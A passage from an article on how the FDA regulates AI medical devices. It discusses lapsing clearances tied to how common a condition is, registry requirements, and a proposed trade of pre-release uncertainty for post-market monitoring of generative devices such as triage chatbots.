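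The lapsing clearance that Lee and colleagues suggested would give makers a strong reason to finish their studies, but the deadline should depend on how common the condition is. A fairly precise estimate of sensitivity needs about 140 cases. A maker with 20 client hospitals that each see ten cases a month could collect that many in under a month. If each hospital saw one case a year, the same study would take seven years, and a two-year clearance would lapse however hard the maker tried. To protect hospitals that depend on the device, the FDA could stop new sales first and give existing users time to switch.

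Under all these options, the maker still needs data from its customers. It would get the data under the American College of Radiology's condition that makers sell only to sites that contribute to a registry, but small practices might then have to choose between paying for the extra work and going without the device.

### The trade the FDA is considering

Four months after it refused the petition, the FDA asked in its discussion paper on generative AI whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. This would be a smaller change than Harrison.ai had requested. The company wanted the agency to stop reviewing a class of products and let each maker decide how much monitoring was enough. Under the trade, the FDA would still review each device and decide how much uncertainty to accept.

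The FDA's guidance on PMA and De Novo decisions already lets it accept monitoring after release in place of some evidence before it when questions about effectiveness remain, though Lenz has found the agency reluctant to do so. She adds that if the FDA does this for generative devices, it might do the same for other types of device.

The reluctance is understandable because a reviewer can withhold authorisation until the maker fills a gap in the evidence, but has much less leverage once hospitals have bought the product. Generative devices make the problem harder. Lenz explains that US quality rules require a maker to verify a device again when its design changes, but a generative device may change continuously or lose accuracy without any single change that would trigger the check. Monitoring the triage chatbot's accuracy would also mean following up patients it told to stay at home, most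 of whom will recover and never contact anyone about the advice.
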